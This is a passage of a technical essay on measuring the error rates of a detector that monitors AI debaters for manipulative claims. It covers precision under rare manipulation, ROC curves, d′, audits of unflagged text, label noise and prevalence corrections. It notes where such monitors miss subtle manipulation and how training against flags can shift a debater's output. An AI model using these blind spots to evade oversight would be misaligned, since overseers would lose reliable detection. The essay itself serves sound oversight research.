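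DeBERTa's false positive rate tripled on new data but stayed low enough for the detector to be useful, so failure on new data is not inevitable. Its training method may explain some of its advantage over ModernBERT, though it is also a much larger model. ModernBERT had done slightly better on the original essays, so a developer who relied on those results would have chosen the detector that did worse on new data.

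A developer setting Bob's threshold would need honest debate speeches written by models that were trying hard to win. The sample would have to cover many topics, and the developer would have to check it again whenever a new model replaced the debater. Training that rewards a debater for avoiding flags changes its speeches further, so error rates measured beforehand may not hold afterward.

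## Which numbers describe the two kinds of error?

Even on a fixed set of test debates, some common summaries of a detector's errors make a poor detector look good. Suppose for now that every reference label is correct, though in practice some would be wrong and some manipulation would go unnoticed.

If 50 of the 1,000 subclaims in a test set are manipulative, the prevalence is 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, Bob catches 40 of the 50 manipulative subclaims, misses 10, and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 fair ones.

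### Why do accuracy and F1 hide the kind of error?

Accuracy is the share of items a detector classifies correctly. Bob is right about 40 manipulative subclaims and 855 fair ones, so his accuracy is 89.5%. The table compares him with a cautious detector that flags very little and a silent one that flags nothing.

| Detector | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
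| Bob | 40 | 10 | 95 | 89.5% | 0.43 |
| Cautious | 16 | 34 | 8 | 95.8% | 0.43 |
| Silent | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |

The silent detector is useless but has a higher accuracy than Bob, because 95% of the subclaims are fair. F1 exposes the silent detector but can't distinguish the other two. In terms of the table's columns,

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

F1 depends on the two kinds of error only through their sum, so a detector can trade one kind for the other. Bob misses 20% of the manipulation and flags 10% of the fair statements. The cautious detector misses 68% of the manipulation and flags less than 1% of the fair statements, yet has the same F1 score.

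F1 also ignores the fair statements that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that the number of these statements can grow without changing the score. If the test included another 9,000 fair subclaims and Bob flagged none of them, his false positive rate would fall from 10% to about 1%, but his F1 would still be 0.43. F1 suits a search engine, whose users don't care how many irrelevant documents it left out, but in a debate the unflagged fair statements are most of what the judge needs to read.

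*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assessed 32 measures against two criteria, and F1 was the only one that met neither. The paper recommends plotting the model's scores separately for each outcome. For Bob, that plot would show how much the scores of fair and manipulative subclaims overlap.

### What happens when manipulation is rare?

A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. Bob raises 135 flags and 40 are right, so his precision is about 30%. If his false positive rate were 0.01 and his sensitivity stayed the same, he would raise 9.5 false alarms on average, and his precision would be about 81%.

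The general formula follows from the same counting. Let π be the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Out of N subclaims, πN are manipulative and Bob catches sπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are fair and he wrongly flags f(1 − π)N of them. Precision is the number caught divided by the number flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The next table applies the formula with a sensitivity of 0.80 throughout.

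| Prevalence | Precision if f = 0.10 | Precision if f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
| 1% | 7% | 45% |

In many test sets, about half the examples are positive, as in the English tests of AI-written persuasion. A developer who tested Bob on such a set would report 89% precision, but if only 5% of the subclaims a judge reviewed were manipulative, most of Bob's flags would be wrong.

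The test set doesn't need to have the same prevalence as real debates, however. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) recommends measuring the two error rates on whichever mix of manipulative and fair statements gives the most precise estimates, then using the formula to calculate precision for any prevalence. Discarding manipulative examples to match the real mix can make the estimates worse. The formula corrects only for how common manipulation is, not for fair statements being harder to classify in real debates than in the test.

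Prevalence can also change which detector appears better. Bob and the cautious detector have the same F1 at a prevalence of 5%, but Bob's is higher at 50% (0.84 versus 0.48) and lower at 1% (0.14 versus 0.30). Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit such reversals by choosing a prevalence that favours their own method, and suggest plotting F1 across a range of prevalences.

### What do the curves show?

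Each threshold gives one pair of error rates. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulative subclaim scores higher than a randomly chosen fair one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a large enough test set, the curve doesn't depend on prevalence, as *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains.

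That independence is useful for comparing detectors, but it can mislead when manipulation is rare. False positive rates of 1% and 10% are close together on the plot, yet at a prevalence of 5% they give precisions of 81% and 30%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, attribute the problem to how easily people misread specificity. For example, they might take Bob's specificity of 90% to mean that his flags are usually right. The area under the curve also includes thresholds nobody would use, such as those at which Bob would flag half of all fair statements.

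A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, also called recall. It makes a large number of false alarms obvious, but the curve shifts with prevalence, so it is hard to interpret unless the developer states the prevalence of the test set.

Researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for rare categories. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this advice. They show that this area and the area under the ROC curve emphasise different mistakes, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer either. Suppose Bob ranks six subclaims from the highest score to the lowest, and the second and sixth are manipulative. Swapping either the first two or the last two raises the ROC area from 0.375 to 0.5. Average precision, a common estimate of the precision-recall area, rises from 0.42 to 0.67 after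 the swap at the top, but only to 0.45 after the swap at the bottom.

The precision-recall area therefore suits a developer who mainly wants the most confident flags to be right. Finding manipulation that gets a low score, such as Eve's calm statistic about the bridge, raises the area less. The measure can also favour some topics over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and found that choosing improvements by this area mainly helped the group with the higher prevalence. On real datasets, the effect was clear only when the groups' prevalences differed widely. If manipulation were much more common in political debates than in technical ones, a developer using this measure might choose a detector that works well mainly on politics.

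A simpler option is to report sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%. This describes a threshold somebody might use, and it means a detector can't score higher by raising more false alarms. Sensitivity alone would not distinguish the two detectors that Thorat and Caines tried on unfamiliar student essays. Both caught most of the AI writing, but one also flagged nearly all the human writing. Thorat and Caines favour a partial ROC area, which counts only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is acceptable and, in the stricter version, the sensitivity is too.

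A fixed false-positive rate can mislead too, because the threshold that gives that rate on one set of debates may give a different rate on new ones. Even a false-positive rate that really is 1% may be too high if manipulation is very rare. At a prevalence of 1%, more than half of Bob's flags would be wrong.

### Is the detector better or only stricter?

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or by building a better detector. Signal detection theory separates the two. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes it as a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint stimulus was present or a defendant is guilty. In the standard version, the scores of fair subclaims form one bell curve and those of manipulative subclaims form another, equally wide but centred on a higher score. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two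 centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half the area under the curve lies to the left of its centre. For Bob, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12. If his false positive rate were 0.01 and his sensitivity stayed the same, d′ would be 3.17.

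The response criterion c describes where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the curves. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula

c = −[z(sensitivity) + z(false positive rate)] / 2

When c is zero, the two error rates are equal. A positive c means the detector leans toward not flagging, and a negative c means it leans toward flagging. Bob's c is 0.22, so he leans slightly toward not flagging.

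If Bob raised his threshold until his false positive rate was 1%, his d′ would stay at 2.12 and his sensitivity would fall from 80% to 42%. His precision would rise to about 69%, but he would miss 29 of the 50 manipulative subclaims. He would need a better detector to reach a precision of 81% while catching 80% of the manipulative subclaims.

In this model, a developer who chooses a threshold to maximise accuracy can miss most of the manipulation. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best threshold from the prevalence and how much each kind of error matters. If both errors matter equally and there are 19 fair subclaims for every manipulative one, Bob should flag a subclaim only when its score is at least 19 times as likely to come from a manipulative subclaim as from a fair one. His false positive rate would then be 0.7% and his accuracy 96%, but he would miss 63% of the manipulation.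 A different threshold would be better if a miss were worse than a false alarm.

These calculations assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width especially doubtful, and a single pair of error rates can't test it. Bob gives numerical scores, so a developer can calculate both rates at several thresholds and plot z(sensitivity) against z(false positive rate). If the assumptions hold, the points should fall near a straight line with a slope of 1. The scores for manipulative arguments could easily be more spread out, because manipulation ranges from crude pressure to carefully framed statistics. In that case d′ changes with the threshold, so a developer should always report the two error rates alongside d′.

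The three-agent proposal uses d′ to measure how well people acting as the judge distinguish true subclaims from false ones. It equates a d′ of 1 with about 75% correct and a d′ of 2 with about 84%, but these percentages come from different test designs.

| d′ | Unbiased yes-or-no judgement | Forced choice between two items | Figure in the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 84% |

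In a yes-or-no test, the judge sees one subclaim and decides whether it is true. H is the share of true subclaims the judge accepts, and F is the share of false ones the judge accepts. With equal numbers of true and false subclaims, the University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the share correct as 0.5 + (H − F)/2. For an unbiased judge, the share correct equals Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position back into a proportion.

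In a forced choice, the judge sees one true and one false subclaim together and picks the true one. This is easier than judging a single subclaim, and the share correct is Φ(d′/√2). Rating subclaims one by one resembles the yes-or-no test, while picking the winner of a debate is closer to a forced choice, so the same percentage correct implies a different d′ for the two tasks.

Forced-choice accuracy also equals the area under the ROC curve. Bob's d′ of 2.12 implies a high area, 0.93, even though 70% of Bob's flags are wrong.

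### Errors per subclaim and errors per debate

A low false positive rate per subclaim can produce a high one per debate. Suppose Bob flags 5% of fair subclaims and Alice makes 20 fair ones. If his errors are independent, the chance that he flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To lower that chance to 5%, Bob would need a false positive rate of about 0.26% per subclaim.

The errors probably aren't independent. The vocabulary of one topic or one debater's style might trigger Bob's false flags, which would then cluster in fewer debates. In the extreme case, he would flag everything Alice said in 5% of debates and nothing in the rest. The rate per subclaim would still be 5%, as it would be with independent errors, but the effect on judges would be very different.

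Counting misses by debate instead of by subclaim can make them look less serious. If Eve makes three manipulative subclaims and Bob has an independent 80% chance of catching each, he catches at least one 99% of the time but all three only 51% of the time. The relevant figure is 51% if Bob's job is to keep manipulation from reaching the judge, though it might be 99% if a single flag makes the judge suspicious of everything Eve says.

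Averages also depend on whether they describe a typical subclaim or a typical debate. Suppose Bob flags 5 of 10 fair subclaims in a short debate and none of 90 in a long one. His false positive rate is 5% across all the subclaims, but the average of the two debates' rates, 50% and 0%, is 25%.

### How certain are the measured rates?

Bob's sensitivity of 80% comes from only 50 manipulative subclaims, so its 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is wide, from 67% to 89%. His false positive rate comes from 950 fair subclaims, so its interval is narrower, from 8% to 12%. At a prevalence of 5%, the ends of these intervals give a precision between about 23% and 36%.

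Estimating a low false positive rate requires an especially large sample, because a small absolute error in the rate has a large effect on precision. If Bob had raised only 10 false alarms, the interval for his false positive rate would run from 0.6% to 1.9%, which corresponds to a precision of about 65% to 89%.

The more familiar interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it is too narrow for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. When a detector makes no errors, the interval shrinks to zero width, as if the true error rate were certain to be zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

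When a test finds no errors, the "rule of three" gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent honest passages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which is the upper limit with 95% confidence. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 300 honest passages could therefore still have a false positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, a debate with 20 honest subclaims has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. To show that fewer than 5% of honest debates get a false flag, a developer would need to test about 60 honest debates and get no false flags.

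#### Resampling whole debates

These intervals treat every subclaim as an independent test, but subclaims from the same debate share a topic, a pair of debaters and a context. If Bob's errors within a debate have a correlation of 0.1, then 300 subclaims from 15 debates, with 20 in each, carry about as much information as 103 independent ones (300 / (1 + 19 × 0.1)). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard errors of real language-model tests up to three times as large.

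One way to allow for it is to resample whole debates, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw debates at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample has as many debates as the original.
2. Keep every subclaim from each debate drawn, and count a debate twice if it came up twice.
3. Calculate both error rates for the new sample.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

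In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling groups of six related comparisons gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so resampling by group doesn't always change the conclusion.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a more conservative version that resamples the items within each group too. Neither version works well without modification when errors are very rare, because resampling test results that contain no false alarms can never produce one. To address this, the paper adds an artificial group to the data before resampling.

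The 68 debates in the detective-story experiment came from only four stories, so they provide little evidence of how results would vary across new stories. A developer testing Bob would need many separate questions as well as many debates.

#### Fixing the threshold first

The developer should choose the threshold on separate validation data and keep it fixed during the final test. Otherwise the result may be good only because the threshold fits the test sample. For example, a developer could set the threshold just above the highest score among 100 honest test subclaims and report no false alarms. Suppose the next debate contains 20 honest subclaims similar in topic and style. The chance that one of them has the highest score of all 120, and so causes a false alarm, is 20/120, or one in six.

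#### Rates for each topic, bias and side

An overall error rate doesn't show whether a detector treats the two sides equally. Suppose 500 of the 950 fair subclaims come from debaters defending the true answer and 450 from their opponents. If Bob flagged 80 of the first group (16%) and 15 of the second (3%), his overall false positive rate would still be 10%, but most of his mistakes would count against the true side. The developer should therefore report both error rates separately for the true and false sides, and for the first and second speakers.

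The developer also needs separate error rates for each topic and type of bias. To find the miss rate for each bias, the developer can group manipulative subclaims by the bias they exploit. Fair subclaims can't be grouped this way because they exploit no bias, so the false positive rate for a bias has to be the share of all subclaims not exploiting it that Bob still flags for it.

These groups quickly become small. With 50 manipulative subclaims and nine types of trigger, each type has five or six examples on average. If Bob caught all six examples of one type, the 95% Wilson interval for his sensitivity would still run from 61% to 100%. No false alarms in 30 fair subclaims on one topic would still be consistent with a false positive rate of about 10%. With 20 groups, we should expect about one of the 95% intervals to miss the true rate by chance, so it helps to decide which groups matter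 most before seeing the results.

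## How can errors be measured when labels are doubtful and most text goes unchecked?

The error rates in the last section depend on having a correct label for every text. In practice, people have time to read only some of the text, and they mislabel some of what they read. Either problem can badly distort the measured rates.

### Finding what Bob missed

Suppose Bob scores 10,000 subclaims and flags 500. Reviewers read all 500 and find that 200 are manipulative, so his precision is 40%. If they read nothing else, they will never see a false negative, so they can't tell whether Bob caught nearly all the manipulation or only a small part of it.

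Reviewers can estimate how many manipulative subclaims went unflagged by auditing a random sample of the unflagged text. If they read 300 of the 9,500 unflagged subclaims and find 6 manipulative ones, that 2% rate suggests about 190 misses in total.

| | Flagged | Unflagged (estimated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Fair | 300 | 9,310 | 9,610 |

The estimated false negative rate is 190/390, or 49%, but this is very uncertain because it rests on only six manipulative subclaims. The exact 95% interval for the manipulative share of unflagged text, which is slightly more cautious than Wilson's, is 0.7% to 4.3%. That implies 70 to 409 misses and a false negative rate of about 26% to 67%. If reviewers read ten times as many subclaims and found 60 manipulative ones, the interval for the false negative rate would narrow to 42% to 55%.

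The false positive rate hardly depends on the audit. It is 300/9,610, or 3.1%, and would be at most 3.2% anywhere in that range. So when manipulation is rare, a developer who reviews only flagged text can estimate the false positive rate quite well, but learns nothing about how much manipulation the classifier misses.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. Bad design was part of the cause. In a set of 220 conversations, a language model recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the final check did not use its notes. The model also had no suitable category for most of what it detected, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or shopping carts under "brand voice". This is one company's product, but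 Bob could fail in the same way. The underlying model might detect that Eve's 99.9% figure hides last winter's faults but have no indicator for recording it.

#### Stratified audits

Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily where they expect misses. Suppose 1,500 of the unflagged subclaims score between 0.3 and 0.7, just under Bob's threshold, and 8,000 score lower. Reviewers read 200 from the higher group and find 20 manipulative (10%), then read 100 from the lower group and find none. Multiplying each group's rate by its size gives an estimated 150 misses in the higher group and none in the lower. Pooling the samples would wrongly give 20/300 of all 9,500, or about 633.

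The estimate is weakest for the lower group. Finding no manipulation in 100 subclaims is still consistent with a rate of about 3%, by the rule of three, and 3% of 8,000 is 240 misses. Bob's false negative rate could therefore be 43% if the group contains no misses, or 66% if it contains 240. Stratifying by Bob's score finds manipulation that he nearly flagged, but he may score the most worrying kind close to zero.

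#### Planted items

A developer can also plant subclaims known to be manipulative and count how many Bob flags. A hundred of these would measure his sensitivity to that kind of manipulation without anyone reading thousands of fair statements. Planted items can also show how much manipulation reviewers overlook in an audit.

The result depends on who wrote the planted items. Writers who set out to produce manipulation may produce obvious examples, and the detectors in Modzelewski and colleagues' tests missed subtle persuasion far more often than open persuasion. Bob might therefore catch 90 of 100 planted items and still miss half the manipulation in real debates. A planted subclaim also has to fit the argument around it, or Bob may flag it because it looks out of place.

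### When the labels are wrong

Suppose 20% of 1,000 subclaims are manipulative. Bob has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The annotators' labels have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and their errors are independent of Bob's.

| True status | Label | Subclaims | Flagged by Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | Manipulative | 170 | 136 |
| Manipulative | Fair | 30 | 24 |
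| Fair | Manipulative | 40 | 4 |
| Fair | Fair | 760 | 76 |

The annotators label 210 subclaims manipulative, and Bob flags 140 of them. He appears to miss the other 70, or 33%, but his true miss rate is 20%. The rates differ because 40 of the 210 are actually fair, and the 36 of those that Bob correctly leaves unflagged are counted as misses. He also flags 100 of the 790 subclaims labelled fair, so his false positive rate appears to be about 13% instead of 10%.

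Label errors matter more when manipulation is rare. At a prevalence of 5%, the same detector and annotators would give an apparent miss rate of 57%, because more than half the subclaims labelled manipulative would be fair.

Reviewers' mistakes can also ruin an audit. If reviewers wrongly call 2% of fair subclaims manipulative, they will report about six misses in 300 unflagged subclaims even when Bob has missed nothing. Other reviewers should therefore check the apparent misses, preferably mixed with unmarked subclaims so that they don't know which are which.

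### Labels that share Bob's mistakes

Independent label errors usually make a good detector look worse than it is, but errors that the detector shares with the annotators can make it look better. Suppose the 30 manipulative subclaims that annotators overlook are all among the 40 that Bob misses, and the 40 fair subclaims they wrongly mark as manipulative are all among the 80 that he wrongly flags. Only 10 of the 210 subclaims labelled manipulative then count as misses, and only 40 of the 790 labelled fair count as false alarms.

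| | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 20% | 10% |
| Measured, independent label errors | 33% | 13% |
| Measured, shared label errors | 5% | 5% |

Bob and the annotators are equally accurate in the last two rows, and only the overlap between their mistakes has changed. People and models might share mistakes because both treat any quoted expert as a suspicious appeal to authority, or because both are less likely to flag a passage that calmly states a statistic.

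Annotators are also likely to share a model's mistakes if they see its answers first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled themes in community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels. Evaluating the model against these labels significantly raised its measured performance. Annotators with suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident. They failed attention checks about as often as the others, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why they adopted the suggestions.

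Replacing people with a panel of models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language models were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A unanimous label can therefore be wrong, and Bob may well make the same mistake if his underlying model resembles those on the panel.

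Models may also be poor auditors of one another's work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 82 scientific papers. Pairs of AI reviewers raised similar criticisms 21% of the time, while pairs of human reviewers did so 3% of the time. An AI auditor might likewise overlook manipulation in the same places as Bob.

#### A classifier that people judged 87.3% correct

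Validating a classifier can leave much about its accuracy unknown. For example, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label messages for Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion: reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. Two annotators each checked 50 messages. For each principle, they saw whether the classifier had answered present or absent and marked the answer correct or incorrect. They marked 87.3% of the 600 answers correct.

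The paper calls the evaluation blind because annotators didn't know which model had written the message or which had classified it. But like the annotators in Lemieux and colleagues' study, they saw the classifier's answers, which may have inflated the figure.

The 87.3% also leaves the two error rates unclear. Annotators accepted 86.2% of the "present" answers and 88.2% of the "absent" ones. The first figure is precision, and neither is sensitivity or specificity. Combined with the overall figure, they imply that roughly 45% of the answers were "present". If so, and if the annotators were always right, sensitivity would be about 86% and the false positive rate about 11%. But these are averages over six principles, and the classifier could do much worse on one of them. For example, it scored 89% on scarcity, but the persuaders seldom used scarcity, so always answering "absent" might have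 scored about as well.

The paper doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed. Its 600 verdicts also cover only 50 messages, so the effective sample is smaller than 600. The 95% interval is 84% to 90% if all the verdicts are independent, but 75% to 94% if the verdicts on each message are perfectly correlated.

Even a perfect score would not show that the classifier detects manipulation, because a fair argument can use any of the six principles. A better validation would have annotators label the messages before seeing any answers, and judge separately whether each use of a principle is manipulative.

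### Keeping the disagreement

Some label errors are slips that a more careful annotator would avoid. But some disagreements between annotators, perhaps including some in BAIT, may have no correct answer, especially if manipulation has no sharp boundary, as Cohen suspects.

Developers often label each text by majority vote and discard the minority labels. If four of ten annotators thought Alice's warning about deaths was manipulative, a majority vote would label it fair, and Bob's flag would count against him as much as a flag on the inspection report. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) tested the consequences for language models that rate other models' outputs. Standard validation, which reduces several human ratings to one, sometimes selected a system that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by an alternative method.

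An alternative is to report how the error rates depend on disputed items. Suppose annotators agree that 100 subclaims are manipulative and 800 are fair, but disagree about another 100. Bob flags 80 of the manipulative subclaims, 40 of the fair ones and 50 of the disputed ones.

| Treatment of disputed subclaims | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20% | 5% |
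| Settle each one in Bob's favour | 13% | 5% |
| Settle each one against Bob | 47% | 11% |

The wide range for misses means that the result depends heavily on the definition of manipulation. Collecting more subclaims would not narrow the range, but a clearer definition might. A developer could also keep the share of annotators who chose each label and test whether Bob's scores rise with that share. Bob would then get credit for giving Alice's disputed warning a middling score.

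### Can a model work out who is wrong?

Latent class models estimate error rates without treating any rater as correct. The method, which dates to Dawid and Skene in 1979, treats each item's true status as unknown and infers the error rates from how often the raters agree. Bob can be one of the raters.

Take three raters, A, B and C. Let π be the prevalence, s each rater's sensitivity and f each rater's false positive rate. The share of subclaims that all three call manipulative should be

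π·s_A·s_B·s_C + (1 − π)·f_A·f_B·f_C

Each of the eight possible patterns of answers has a similar equation. The eight shares add up to 1, so only seven are independent, which is just enough to estimate the prevalence and six error rates. Two raters give only three independent shares for five unknowns, which is not enough without further assumptions.

The basic model assumes that:

- every subclaim really is either manipulative or fair
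- each rater's error rates are the same for all subclaims of a given status
- the raters' errors are independent once the true status is fixed
- the raters do better than chance, since otherwise the data would fit equally well with the two labels swapped

The most doubtful assumption here is that raters make errors independently. If all three raters treat expert quotations as manipulation, their agreement will raise the model's estimate of their accuracy. The model may then sort subclaims by whether they quote an expert, and estimate low error rates for detecting "manipulation".

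*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models' errors can depend on one another in any way, because the models share training data, benchmarks and methods. Without independence, the patterns of agreement between models give only a range of possible values. Asking one model repeatedly has a similar problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), repeated answers about the same item were strongly correlated for every model and instruction tested, and a latent class model that ignored this correlation gave biased estimates and understated their uncertainty. The paper adds a parameter for the correlation, which should make the uncertainty estimates more realistic but probably can't reveal a mistake that the language model makes every time.

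### How common is manipulation?

A developer may want to know how often a debater manipulates, for example to check whether a new training method has made manipulation more common. The share of subclaims that Bob flags is a poor estimate because it includes his false alarms and leaves out the manipulation he misses.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let q be the share of subclaims that Bob flags. It consists of the manipulative subclaims he catches and the fair ones he wrongly flags:

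q = sπ + f(1 − π) = f + (s − f)π

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the last section, Bob flagged 135 of 1,000 subclaims with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10. The formula gives (0.135 − 0.10)/0.70, or 5%, which was the true prevalence.

The denominator, s − f, is Youden's J, which also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags fair and manipulative text equally often. It doesn't depend on prevalence, but it gives the two kinds of error equal weight. Bob's J is 0.70, the same as that of a detector with a sensitivity of 0.71 and a false positive rate of 0.01.

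A low J makes the correction unstable, because dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in q changes the estimate by 1.4 points when J is 0.70 and by 10 points when J is 0.10. Small errors in f matter too, especially when manipulation is rare. If Bob's false positive rate were really 0.12, the estimated prevalence would fall from 5% to 2.2%, and if it were 0.08, it would rise to 7.6%.

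*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method also requires the detector to do better than chance. A detector that never flags anything has a J of zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the check that passed every conversation, since passing them all gave no information about how many defects there were.

#### Lessons from AI graders

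Researchers have recently applied the correction to language models that mark other models' answers. These are usually called "LLM judges", but here they are called "AI graders" to distinguish them from the judge of a debate. Like Bob, they produce cheap, imperfect labels for large amounts of text, and people can check only a small sample.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates a grader's sensitivity and specificity from human labels, then uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the grader's results. It also calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test data and the human labels. The method was tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correction brought the average error for six models close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true value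 in 95% to 99% of trials.

They also work out how to divide the human labelling. For Bob, with a prevalence of 5%, their approximation suggests labelling about 4.5 fair subclaims for every manipulative one, because most of the text is fair and measuring his false positive rate precisely therefore matters more.

But the human labels might give a more precise estimate without Bob. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven AI graders that Lee and colleagues plotted would have given a less variable estimate than the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, at a prevalence of 5%, Bob's corrected estimate would have about four times the variance of one from a simple random sample labelled by humans, even if Bob scored unlimited text.

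Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources differently. Suppose Bob flags 13.5% of a large collection, and reviewers label a random 500 subclaims from it. Bob flags 14.0% of the sample, but reviewers judge only 5.6% manipulative. His rate is 8.4 points too high there, so the method subtracts 8.4 from 13.5 and estimates a prevalence of 5.1%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the reviewers' 5.6% and subtracts a fraction of the 0.5-point difference between Bob's rates on the sample and the full collection. For Bob the best fraction is about 0.28, which gives 5.5%. A weaker detector gets a smaller fraction, so the estimate relies more on the human labels.

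Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is never more variable than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, provided the labelled sample is drawn at random from the same data. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with only 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models and values of J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the share of votes a model won were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. With Rogan–Gladen they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which ruled out few possible values because a share must lie between 0 and 1.

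Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen has the advantage of staying unbiased when prevalence differs between the labelled data and the new data, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can become biased in that case, so it generally needs fresh labels. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so neither would reveal a mistake that Bob shares with the annotators.

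### Can a developer reuse the calibration for a new debater?

Reusing old labels avoids the expense of new ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the error rates change. Two AI graders marked answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals.

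| Method | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

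With a shared calibration, the correction confidently picked the wrong model and was further from the truth than the raw grades. The graders were much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (J of 0.38 and 0.53). PPI++ picked the right model but overstated its lead.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared calibration, but a shared calibration can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one grader and 5.7 with the other. The intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

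The same reversal could happen if a developer calibrated Bob on one debater and used him on another. In this invented example, the new debater manipulates twice as often but more subtly, so Bob's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% while his false positive rate stays at 10%.

| | Old debater | New debater |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence of manipulation | 10% | 20% |
| Bob's sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
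| Share of subclaims flagged | 17% | 16% |
| Estimate with the old calibration | 10% | 8.6% |

The developer would conclude that the new debater is slightly more honest. Sensitivity could plausibly fall this far, because the detectors that Modzelewski and colleagues tested missed a lot of subtle persuasion.

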